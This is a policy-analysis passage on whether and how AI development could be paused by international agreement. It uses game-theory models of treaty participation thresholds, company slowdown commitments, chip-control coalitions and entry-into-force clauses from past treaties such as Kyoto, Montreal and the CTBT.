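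The leader's loss from trying a pause is easier to estimate. In the earlier example, the leader would reach the dangerous capability in month 24 and the holdout in month 32. If the leader pauses for three months, gets no response and resumes at its old speed, it reaches the capability in month 27. The pause has then delayed the capability's arrival by three months and cut the leader's lead from eight months to five. The leader would lose its whole lead if it paused for more than eight months.

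Lifland proposes a national version, in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States would need the talks to succeed or clearly fail within that time, but treaties with serious inspections have usually taken longer. China could also prolong the talks while its companies caught up.

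Irving also points out that a company making a conditional promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really pausing, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. He therefore doubts Alexander's view that a conditional pause is strictly easier to obtain than an unconditional one. A government would have better intelligence, but its voters and officials would disagree about what the evidence meant.

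According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Amodei said in December 2026 that he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. This condition protects the American lead, but nobody slows down while negotiations continue. A participation threshold works the same way, because members' duties begin only once enough states have joined.

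Some of the debate about pausing AI concerns a unilateral pause, which few people propose. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Astral Codex Ten, is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps describing a pause for both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter finally says the real worries are that China might refuse or cheat.

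### The slowdown commitments of September 2026

AI companies faced a version of this problem in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

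In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September, the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Their commitments were much narrower. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on mutual action and to some extent on regulation. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. Under Amodei's plan, for example, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limits on the pace of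 progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it legally difficult without government help, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic later decided on its own to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continued, and in Lifland's model the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

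Lifland expects more from a rule that makes a company wait before using a newly finished model for AI research. Anthropic agreed to try a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain, but an agreement that stopped only large training runs while research continued could clearly gain far less time than its length suggests.

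The episode suggests that developers will make small sacrifices alone but want others to join them before making large ones. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's delay will lead any rival to slow down. Companies also have an advantage that states lack, because a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once by law.

### Coalitions that control chips

MIRI agrees that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, but it doesn't think an agreement needs every country. It thinks a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter dangerous projects elsewhere, detect them and, if necessary, disrupt them. Scher and colleagues believe that if the United States and China were both very worried about superintelligence, a coalition they led could bring other developers in or hold them back enough to remove the threat.

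This is plausible for a small holdout. The estimate of a couple of years is for a joint halt with no enforcement elsewhere, so denying chips to everyone else should make it longer, though nobody has calculated by how much. But the plan assumes that the countries with the most chips have joined, and MIRI calls their membership vital. If the United States or China is the holdout, the coalition loses much of its control over chips and faces a developer that already has plenty of them.

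The means of disruption also look much weaker against a major power. MIRI describes escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A coalition might do this to a small country, but threatening to seize data centres in a state with nuclear weapons would risk a war, so that state might not believe the threat. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to countries that pursue dangerous technology, yet North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. If one careless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single such failure would defeat the agreement's purpose.

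A holdout could also cause an agreement to collapse even before building anything dangerous. MIRI warns that members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they saw a rival rushing to build superintelligence and weren't sure they could stop it. The delay from the agreement would then end when members lost confidence, possibly well before the holdout reached the dangerous capability.

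The Berkeley-led group's proposal could make chip control last longer. Manufacturers would stop making AI chips that can train new models and instead make chips that are only practical for running approved ones. Over time these would replace most or all of the older chips. Smuggled new chips could not in practice be used to train a leading model, so members could keep buying AI hardware without creating a supply of training chips for holdouts to steal. The proposal would not help with chips that a holdout already owned or could make itself, and China already has AI chips and can make more.

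## How a participation threshold changes what states choose

Denying chips to a holdout works badly if the holdout can make its own, so drafters would much rather have every major developer state in the agreement from the start. They can press for this by setting a high participation threshold. Economists have studied thresholds with a simple model of treaty-making, mostly for environmental treaties. In that model, a threshold can raise membership from four states to ten, but only if each state believes that its refusal to join would lead the others to abandon the agreement.

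### Ten equal states and no threshold

Imagine ten identical states that can each restrain their AI development or carry on. Whenever one state holds back, all ten gain 1, including the state itself, because the risk to everyone falls. Holding back costs that state 3.5 in lost income and power. If k states hold back:

payoff for a state that holds back = k − 3.5

payoff for a state that carries on = k

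If all ten states hold back, each gets 6.5. But whatever the others do, a state is 2.5 better off not holding back, because it gains 1 and loses 3.5 from its own restraint. Without an agreement, no state holds back and each gets 0.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, adds a treaty to this kind of game. States first decide whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, while each non-member chooses what is best for itself. Barrett assumes that members always comply with the treaty, so free riding is the only obstacle.

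Three members would each lose 0.5 by holding back, so they would not do it. Four members would each gain 0.5 by holding back. If one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5, so all four stay. A fifth state would not join, since it gets 4 outside and would get 1.5 inside. For the same reason, any member of a group of five would leave. Only a coalition of four is stable, and its members get 0.5 each while the six free riders get 4 each.

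The stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. The table applies this rule to four different costs.

| Cost of holding back | Stable coalition | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

When a state gives up little by holding back, two of the ten states are enough to make it worthwhile, and the other eight don't join them. When a state gives up a lot, nine have to hold back together before any of them gains, and even then they gain little. Barrett concludes that a treaty can keep nearly every country in the world as a member only when the total benefit is small.

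Barrett also argues that free riding is the harder problem and that preventing it mostly secures compliance too. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member, so any threat that stops states from leaving will also stop them from cheating. This works only if states can see what the others are doing, which Barrett assumes. A secret training run would break that assumption, so an AI agreement would still need inspections even if it had solved free riding.

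### A threshold of ten

Now suppose the treaty binds no one until all ten states ratify. If the other nine have ratified, the tenth can no longer benefit from their restraint without joining. It gets 6.5 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so it joins. Every other state faces the same choice. Ratifying early is also safe, because a state has no duty to hold back until all the others have ratified.

The threshold allows a treaty to succeed if every state expects it to, which was not true without the threshold. But it does not guarantee success. If two states refuse, neither can bring the treaty into force by changing its mind alone, so both might as well go on refusing.

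Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states that would like to free ride agree to a participation threshold. In their model, countries first set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and only then choose how much to do. They find that all countries may agree on a threshold even when some do not intend to sign.

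The ten-state example shows why. If exactly seven states join, the members get 3.5 each and the three outsiders get 7, so the outsiders also prefer a coalition of seven to one of four. A government that doesn't yet know whether it will be a member can average the two outcomes. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, do this by assuming that each state has the same chance of ending up inside. With a coalition of s states, the expected payoff is:

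(s/10) × (s − 3.5) + (1 − s/10) × s = 0.65 × s

That comes to 2.6 for a coalition of four, about 4.6 for seven and 6.5 for ten. On these assumptions, every state would vote for a threshold of ten.

### Why the threat to do nothing is weak

Suppose nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses. Under the treaty, the nine should do nothing and get 0. But if they signed a new agreement among themselves, they would get 5.5 each. The tenth state would then get 9, more than the 6.5 it would get by joining, so it will refuse if it expects the nine to go ahead without it.

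A second state can then reason in the same way, because the remaining eight would still gain 4.5 each. This continues until only four are left. If one of those four refused, the other three would be better off doing nothing, so the threat is now believable. Barrett's test is that a threshold requiring every state to join works only if the number of states is no more than the sum of the cost and the benefit, divided by the benefit. In this example that limit is 4.5, so such a threshold would work with four states but not with ten.

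Barrett shows that the same limit applies when states deal with each other year after year. They could agree that a state which breaks the deal has to make amends by holding back alone for a time while the others carry on. But each of the other nine gets a payoff of only 1 during that time, whereas everybody gets 6.5 if they forgive the offender at once. They would be tempted to forgive, and a state that knows this has little to fear from breaking the deal.

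A weak threat also rewards whoever refuses first. Barrett notes that if the states in his model decide one after another, the early ones stay out and the last ones have to join. In the example, the first six would refuse and the remaining four would join. In *Not It*, McEvoy found that people who could opt out of such a coalition were more likely to rush to do so when free riding paid more.

In practice, nine governments might find it hard to start again without the tenth. They would need a new text and new ratifications, and some of them may have promised their voters to act only if a rival did. Europe has faced a similar choice in climate talks. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the European Community offered a carbon and energy tax in 1992 if other rich countries adopted the same one, and dropped it when they refused. Before the Kyoto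 Protocol, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did too. They refused again, and Europe eventually accepted a cut of 8%.

Europe carried out its threat the first time and went ahead with a smaller cut the second time, but neither offer got the others to match it. Barrett thinks the Kyoto Protocol's own condition for entry into force also did little to change behaviour. He points out in his earlier paper that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds required, which suggests to him that a threshold usually helps willing states move together and less often deters free riders.

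All of this assumes that each state's restraint does some good on its own. If one careless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, as MIRI fears, restraint by nine states may do almost no good while the tenth carries on. The nine would then lose 3.5 each by restraining themselves without the tenth, so the tenth would have good reason to believe that they would give up. The threat behind a threshold that requires every major developer state is therefore most believable when a partial agreement is least useful. Governments that expect even a partial agreement to gain them valuable time would find it harder to make the same threat.

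### Leakage and the tipping point

At a leakage rate of 25%, the smallest worthwhile coalition grows from four states to five. Each member's restraint lowers the worldwide total by only three quarters as much as it would without leakage, so it is worth 0.75 to every state instead of 1. Four members would each lose 0.5 (0.75 × 4 − 3.5 = −0.5), while five would each gain 0.25. A sixth state would still rather stay out.

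Leakage also affects whether the threat to do nothing is believable. If the leakage rate stayed at 25% with only one state outside, the other nine would each gain 3.25 by going ahead, compared with 5.5 without leakage. At 61% they would gain almost nothing, so their threat would become believable. If the United States stayed out of an AI agreement and took in most of the displaced training, the other states might well be in that position.

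Members can also penalize states that stay out, for example by restricting trade. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider, and assume no leakage to keep the arithmetic simple. The total penalty on each outsider then grows with the number of members.

| Other states already in | Stay out, no penalty | Stay out, with penalty | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
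| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

With five others in, a state gets 2.5 whether or not it joins. With six others in, it does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each additional member. Seven members is therefore the tipping point, because none of them wants to leave and each remaining state does better by joining. Membership should then rise to ten.

Below the tipping point, the agreement could still stall at four members, because a fifth state would get 2 outside and only 1.5 inside. A threshold of seven avoids this by letting states ratify early without holding back alone. By the time the treaty binds them, the penalty is large enough to keep them in. The threshold also no longer depends on an empty threat not to go ahead without the seventh state. Even if the other six did go ahead, the seventh would join, because it would get 3.5 inside and 3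 outside.

Barrett describes joining a treaty with such penalties as a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most of the others do. The underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would prefer not to restrain itself if it could avoid the penalties.

The tipping point depends on the size of the penalty:

a state joins if penalty per member × number of other members > 2.5

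If the penalty were 0.3 per member, a state would join only after nine others had joined, so the threshold would have to be ten. At 0.25, even nine members could not impose a large enough penalty, so there is no tipping point. A holdout may also profit from the work that moves to it. If those profits are worth 1 and leakage is 25%, a state facing a penalty of 0.5 per member joins only after eight others have joined.

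A charge that only cancels out leakage would not have this effect. In his 2008 article, Barrett distinguishes border taxes, which stop foreign producers from gaining an advantage, from trade restrictions meant to make countries join. With a perfect border tax, the stable coalition in the example returns to four countries, and the other six still free ride.

The example assumes that members will always impose the penalties and that doing so won't hurt them. Trade restrictions usually hurt both sides, and Barrett warns that threats to impose strong ones may not be credible. The Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, is the best-known treaty to have tried such restrictions.

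### What people did in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested thresholds on 72 people in twelve groups of six, which stayed the same for 20 rounds. In each round, each person had something worth 10 to keep or contribute. In half of the groups, every contribution was worth about 4.5 to each of the six members, so the group earned most if everybody contributed. In the other half, only the first three contributions were worth anything, so three contributors were enough.

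Each group first had a minute to vote on a threshold, and its members could see how the others were leaning. The threshold with the most votes won. The members then decided one after another whether to join, knowing how many had already joined or refused. If enough people joined, everyone who had joined had to contribute. Otherwise, nobody had to.

| | Best if all six contribute | Three are enough |
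|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the most profitable threshold | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Coalition formed after that choice | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Coalition formed under any threshold | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When the group needed everyone, the threshold of six worked 95% of the time. Groups also earned well above what groups earned in three similar experiments without thresholds, cited by McEvoy and colleagues, where earnings were 22%, 58% and 61% of the maximum. The designs differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

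When three contributors were enough, more than half of the coalitions that should have formed with a threshold of three did not form. In the simplest version, a contributor to such a coalition ended the round with 13.5 and a free rider with 23.5. If the coalition failed, everyone kept 10. A person who blocked the coalition by refusing to join gave up 3.5 to stop three free riders from earning 10 more than the blocker would have. In 18 of the 31 failures, the blocker had voted for the threshold of three. These people may have hoped that others would contribute, and then refused when their own contribution was needed.

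McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. In their model, people subtract from their earnings some multiple of the average amount by which the other five are ahead of them. Each member of a three-person coalition earns 10 less than the three non-members and the same as the other two members, so the average gap is 6. A member who subtracts more than 58% of that gap would prefer no coalition. Some groups avoided the problem by requiring all six to contribute, although the last three contributions were wasted. Each member then earned 13.5, as in a coalition of three, but nobody earned 23.5 by staying out.

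Fairness may not be the only reason people refused. Because the groups stayed together, some may have been trying to push others into contributing in later rounds. With only twelve groups, a few stubborn individuals could also have had a large effect on the results.

The experiment probably overstates how well thresholds would work between governments. When a threshold of six failed, the software ended the round and paid everyone 10. Five willing players could not then form a coalition without the sixth, as nine willing states could. The 95% success rate shows that people respond when they are certain that missing the threshold rules out any coalition.

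The blocked coalitions are more worrying for a partial AI agreement, because some governments might refuse to hold back while a holdout carried on and benefited from their restraint, even if they would gain from the agreement themselves. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that real treaties may set their thresholds too high in order to limit what free riders can gain.

### When two developers dominate

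States are far from equal in AI. Take a different example with two large states and eight small ones. When a large state holds back, every state gains 4, and the large state pays 6.5. When a small state holds back, every state gains 0.25, and the small state pays 0.2, so small states hold back in any case and together provide 2. Each large state then faces these payoffs:

| | Other large state holds back | Other large state carries on |
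|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| **This state carries on** | 6 | 2 |

A threshold that counts states would fail here. If the treaty needed eight ratifications out of ten, the eight small states could bring it into force without either large one, and nothing important would change. The treaty would have to name the two large states, or require the ratifying states to hold a share of the world's compute that nobody could reach without them.

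If the treaty requires both large states, each gets 3.5 by joining and 2 by staying out, so both join. The threat to do nothing is believable this time, because a large state that went ahead alone would get −0.5, while carrying on as before would give it 2. Barrett finds that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in his model, which is a good reason not to treat an agreement between the United States and China as hopeless merely because large climate treaties have struggled. But each government must still be able to see quickly whether the other is complying.

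Requiring both large states to join also gives each a veto. If one joins and the other follows, the eight small states gain 8 each, or 64 in total. Either large state could refuse to ratify until it received much of that gain, perhaps as money, technology or concessions on an unrelated issue, and both could try this at once.

A veto is more dangerous if one of the two doesn't believe in the risk. Suppose it values all restraint at half of what the others do. It would get −1.5 from joint restraint and 1 if both carried on, so it would refuse, whatever the threshold. The others would have to offer it more than 2.5 to join, or impose a penalty of that size for staying out. The effects of penalties are hard to predict when countries differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries with different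 fuel demand and different damage from pollution. In its model, the threat of an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how unequal the groups were.

The models above ignore the gains lost while waiting for a reluctant state to join. Suppose the payoffs in the example of ten equal states arrive every year until a dangerous capability appears in five years. A coalition of four that starts at once produces a total gain of 26 a year, or 130 over the five years. If the states wait two years and all ten then join, the total gain is 65 a year for three years, or 195. If only four start after the wait, it is 78. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 44% chance that all ten will join. If the dangerous capability is four years away, the chance must be at least 67%. If it is three years away, waiting is worse even if all ten are certain to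 join, because the total gain would be 65 instead of 78.

### Counting capacity instead of states

Because developers differ so much in size, it makes sense to measure participation by coverage, the share of the relevant AI capacity that is inside the agreement and under reliable inspection. A simple model of AI regulation then lets the value of membership rise with coverage. In this invented version, membership is worth 10 at full coverage and following the rules costs 3. Inspectors wrongly penalise an honest member 5% of the time, and the penalty is 20:

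gain from joining = 10 × coverage − 3 − 0.05 × 20

States benefit from joining once the agreement covers more than 40% of capacity. If capacity is divided like the world's compute, with about 72% in the United States and 10% in China, an agreement without the United States could cover at most 28%, so no state would have a reason to join. An agreement without China could cover 90%.

In the same model, heavier penalties deter cheating but also discourage honest states from joining, while better inspection deters cheating without discouraging them. Suppose a member would gain 6 by secretly breaking the rules, after subtracting the cost of hiding it. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 45 percentage points. With a penalty of 20, the expected loss is 9, which is enough to deter cheating. If inspectors catch only a quarter, the penalty has to rise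 above 30. Honest members then have more to lose from a mistaken accusation, so the coverage at which joining becomes worthwhile rises from 40% to 45%.

The model has a serious weakness, though, because it sets every outsider's payoff to zero. In the ten-state example, outsiders gained as much as members did from each state's restraint, which was the only reason to free ride. If outsiders in this model received 4 at full coverage, joining would be worthwhile only above 67% coverage. If they received 8, joining would never be worthwhile, even if every other state had joined.

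The value of membership also won't rise smoothly when one country holds most of the capacity. Coverage would jump by 72 percentage points when the United States joined, so most other states might wait for that decision. Most of the 10 units that membership is worth would have to come from things that members can keep from outsiders, such as chips, access to the best models or access to members' markets, because outsiders would also benefit from a safer world.

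## What entry-into-force clauses require, and what one for AI could require

Drafters usually set a participation threshold in one of three ways. A head count requires a certain number of states, whichever they are. A weighted share requires states that together account for a set share of some total, such as world emissions. A named list requires particular states. The choice matters a great deal for AI because compute is so concentrated that a clause can easily make participation by the United States essential and participation by China optional.

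| Treaty | Condition | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | Any 50 states | July 2017 | January 2021 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states or regional organisations with two-thirds of world consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
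| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |

These treaties asked for very different sacrifices, so the dates alone don't show which kind of clause works best.

### Head counts

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect without any nuclear-armed states, and none has joined since. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty overview*, 122 states voted for the text, one voted against and one abstained. The fiftieth ratification arrived on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later. Every nuclear-armed state and most NATO countries had boycotted the negotiations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

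The treaty's supporters chose this deliberately because they hoped to make nuclear weapons less legitimate, and a clause that named the nuclear powers would have let any one of them keep the ban from taking effect. An AI agreement with the same clause could enter into force with 50 states that together hold less than a fifth of the world's compute. It might establish a norm and some rules for inspection, but it would mostly restrict training that its members weren't doing.

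### Weighted shares

To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 1986. *Article 16*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, also set 1 January 1989 as the earliest start date, and enough governments ratified in time for the protocol to start that day.

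Kyoto's condition was narrower. The 55 states had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries could help to make up the 55 states, but not the 55%. The United States produced 36.1% of the group's emissions, Russia 17.4% and Japan 8.5%. At first no country had a veto, because the treaty could start with up to 45% of those emissions outside it. Then, in 2001, the United States rejected the protocol:

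everyone except the United States: 100 − 36.1 = 63.9%

everyone except the United States and Russia: 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5%

Russia could now block the treaty by itself. Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out until 2007, so Japan and Germany could each block it too.

Russia used its position to win concessions. At talks in Marrakesh in 2001, the other countries agreed to nearly double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this could only help the case for ratifying. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005. The protocol had reached the required number of ratifying states two and a half years before Russia ratified, when Iceland became the 55th, according to Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto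 Protocol*.

Russia gave up little in return. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them far below it.

An AI agreement could give China the veto that Russia held over Kyoto. Suppose drafters expected the United States to stay out and required ratification by countries with only 20% of the world's compute. Countries other than the United States together have about 28%, but without China they have only 18%. China could then ask for chips or trade concessions before it ratified.

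The Paris Agreement's entry-into-force threshold counted global greenhouse gas emissions. Article 21, which the reference site Lewik reproduces, uses the latest figures that states had reported by the day they adopted the text, which prevented later arguments about whose emissions had risen. The United States and China, which together produced about 38% of emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. Neither had a veto, because the remaining countries produced about 62%, enough to meet the threshold without them. But Paris lets each country choose its own target, so joining committed a government to much less than a cap on AI training would.

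### Named lists

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force after 30 years. It needs ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex, as UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains. These were the members of the negotiating forum that had nuclear power stations or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The Arms Control Association divides the list into the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and 35 others. Because the drafters chose states by their technical capacity, they gave a veto to countries very unlikely to test a bomb, such as Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

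Those two have ratified, but others have not. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44. The missing nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. A joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs 29 years after the treaty opened for signature expresses regret over Russia's reversal and urges the nine to ratify without further delay. The states that have ratified can do little more than urge, because the treaty doesn't let them remove a state from the list of 44.

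Being on the list can itself make a government less willing to join. In 1996 India refused to sign and objected strongly to a clause that prevented the treaty from entering into force without India's ratification.

A long list is also fragile for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose each named state has an independent 90% chance of ratifying within a few years:

chance that all ratify = 0.9^(number of named states)

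If each country named in the clause has an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 81% with 2 countries, 59% with 5, and about 1% with 44. In reality, the decisions depend on one another. Several governments may be waiting for the United States, and some of them might ratify if it does.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons could enter into force only after three named states (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and any 40 others had ratified it. It entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France already had nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not require their ratification, so they could not delay it. It also did not bind them until they joined in 1992.

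### AI agreements so far

Most international AI agreements have no participation threshold because they are not treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review earlier government efforts, such as the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the G7's Hiroshima process. They report that researchers commonly criticize many of these for relying on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

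The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI, instead uses a head count with a low threshold. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of which must come from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The United States signed in 2024, while China took no part in the drafting. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used, but it does not limit training.

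In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported. They promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing in some cases, but agreed on no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Other initiatives from 2026 include the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and work by the United States and China on an incident channel and "minimum guardrails". None has brought a training cap into force.

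The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a binding training threshold. It treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk and imposes extra safety duties on their developers. Developers that carry out those duties can train models of any size.

### What the proposed treaties require

The MIRI draft describes American and Chinese membership as essential but doesn't make it a condition for entry into force. Its closing articles cover revision, duration and withdrawal, and set no participation threshold. If negotiators didn't add one, the Vienna Convention's default rule would require every negotiating state to consent, so with 60 states negotiating, any one of them could hold up the treaty. MIRI surely doesn't intend this, since Scher and colleagues expect real negotiators to rewrite much of the text, but failing to fix it would be a serious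 mistake.

In practice, the draft's institutions require both the United States and China to take part. The two countries are the first two members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The council can take new decisions only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can begin, inspectors representing both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing. An agreement without China would therefore need a different council and approval process, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

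*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of its 15 articles sets a participation threshold either. Its council has 15 seats, one for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten for elected members. The council needs ten members present and decides most questions by majority, so it could legally operate even if all five permanent members stayed out. The two texts share most of their technical rules but imply quite different answers about which states are indispensable.

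Taiwan is a problem for any clause because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could probably not ratify in the ordinary way, since the United Nations and most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement it has for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could make a similar arrangement a condition for entry into force without calling it a ratification.

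Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require audits of models above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause development if their AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. They write that the treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective, but they do not specify a number of ratifications or a minimum share of compute. Their treaty may be easier to join than MIRI's because it lets development continue until an institute objects, but a state that expected its own models to fail the audits would have much the same reason to stay out of either one.

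Finke assumes a membership of the NATO states and China instead of proposing an entry-into-force clause. These 33 states have at least 82% of the world's compute and include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. But Taiwan and South Korea are outside NATO, so the members would have no direct authority over TSMC or the main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Finke describes the states left outside as much weaker, which is true of their current ability to train leading models but less true of their ability to supply chips to anyone who wants to train one.

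### Which coalitions would pass

The table shows whether each of five coalitions would meet three hypothetical entry-into-force clauses for an AI treaty. The head-count clause is modeled on the one in the nuclear weapons ban treaty. The weighted-share clause is modeled on the Montreal Protocol's, with compute in place of ozone-depleting substances. The compute shares are Epoch AI's estimates, based on where the compute is located.

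| Coalition | Share of compute | Any 50 states | 11 states with two-thirds of compute | The US and China, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the US and China | 18% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except the US | 28% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except China | 90% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The US and China alone | 82% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| NATO states and China | At least 82% | Fails | Passes | Passes |

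The head count gives almost the opposite of the right result, because it accepts a coalition with 18% of the world's compute and rejects both coalitions that include the two leading countries. Kyoto and Paris also required 55 states. If an AI treaty copied this requirement, Finke's 33 members would have to wait for 22 more ratifications, which might add very little compute. A head count can make a treaty look more legitimate, but a minimum of 11 states would be enough for that and would cause much less delay.

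If the clause requires members to hold more than 28% of the world's compute, the agreement cannot enter into force without the United States. No other country's membership is necessary unless the requirement exceeds 90%, at which point China's is too. A requirement that high would also give a veto to any group of other countries that held a tenth of the world's compute, which is a little over half of the total held by all countries besides the United States and China.

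Even a requirement of 91% might not work, because nobody knows China's share that precisely. Abecassis and colleagues put it at 15%, but China owns only about 5% if chips are counted by speed and smuggled ones are left out. If negotiators used the 5% figure, everyone else would hold 95%, and the agreement could take effect without China.

Drafters could change the denominator, as Kyoto's did when they counted only industrialised countries' emissions. They might require the United States by name, plus countries with two-thirds of the compute outside it. China has 10 of the 28 percentage points outside the United States, so the other countries could reach only 64% and would need China to join. On the estimates from Abecassis and colleagues, they would reach 40%. But if compute is counted by ownership, the United States has 71% and China 5%, so the others would reach 83% and could go ahead without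 China. Requiring China by name as well would avoid a dispute over which figures to use.

A list that named only the United States and China would still leave out the states that control the chip supply. Adding the Netherlands and South Korea and requiring an arrangement for Taiwan would fix this, but it would give more parties a veto over entry into force. Including them matters more if drafters expect a capable holdout that will want to buy chips. But if the United States and China had both joined, the remaining states would have little compute to start with, and the two leaders could probably pressure chip-making states into joining soon after the treaty took effect.

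### What a weighted share could count

Negotiators may still want a weighted share, for instance to ensure that the countries just behind the two leaders also join. They would have to decide what to count, and the obvious measures go out of date at very different speeds.

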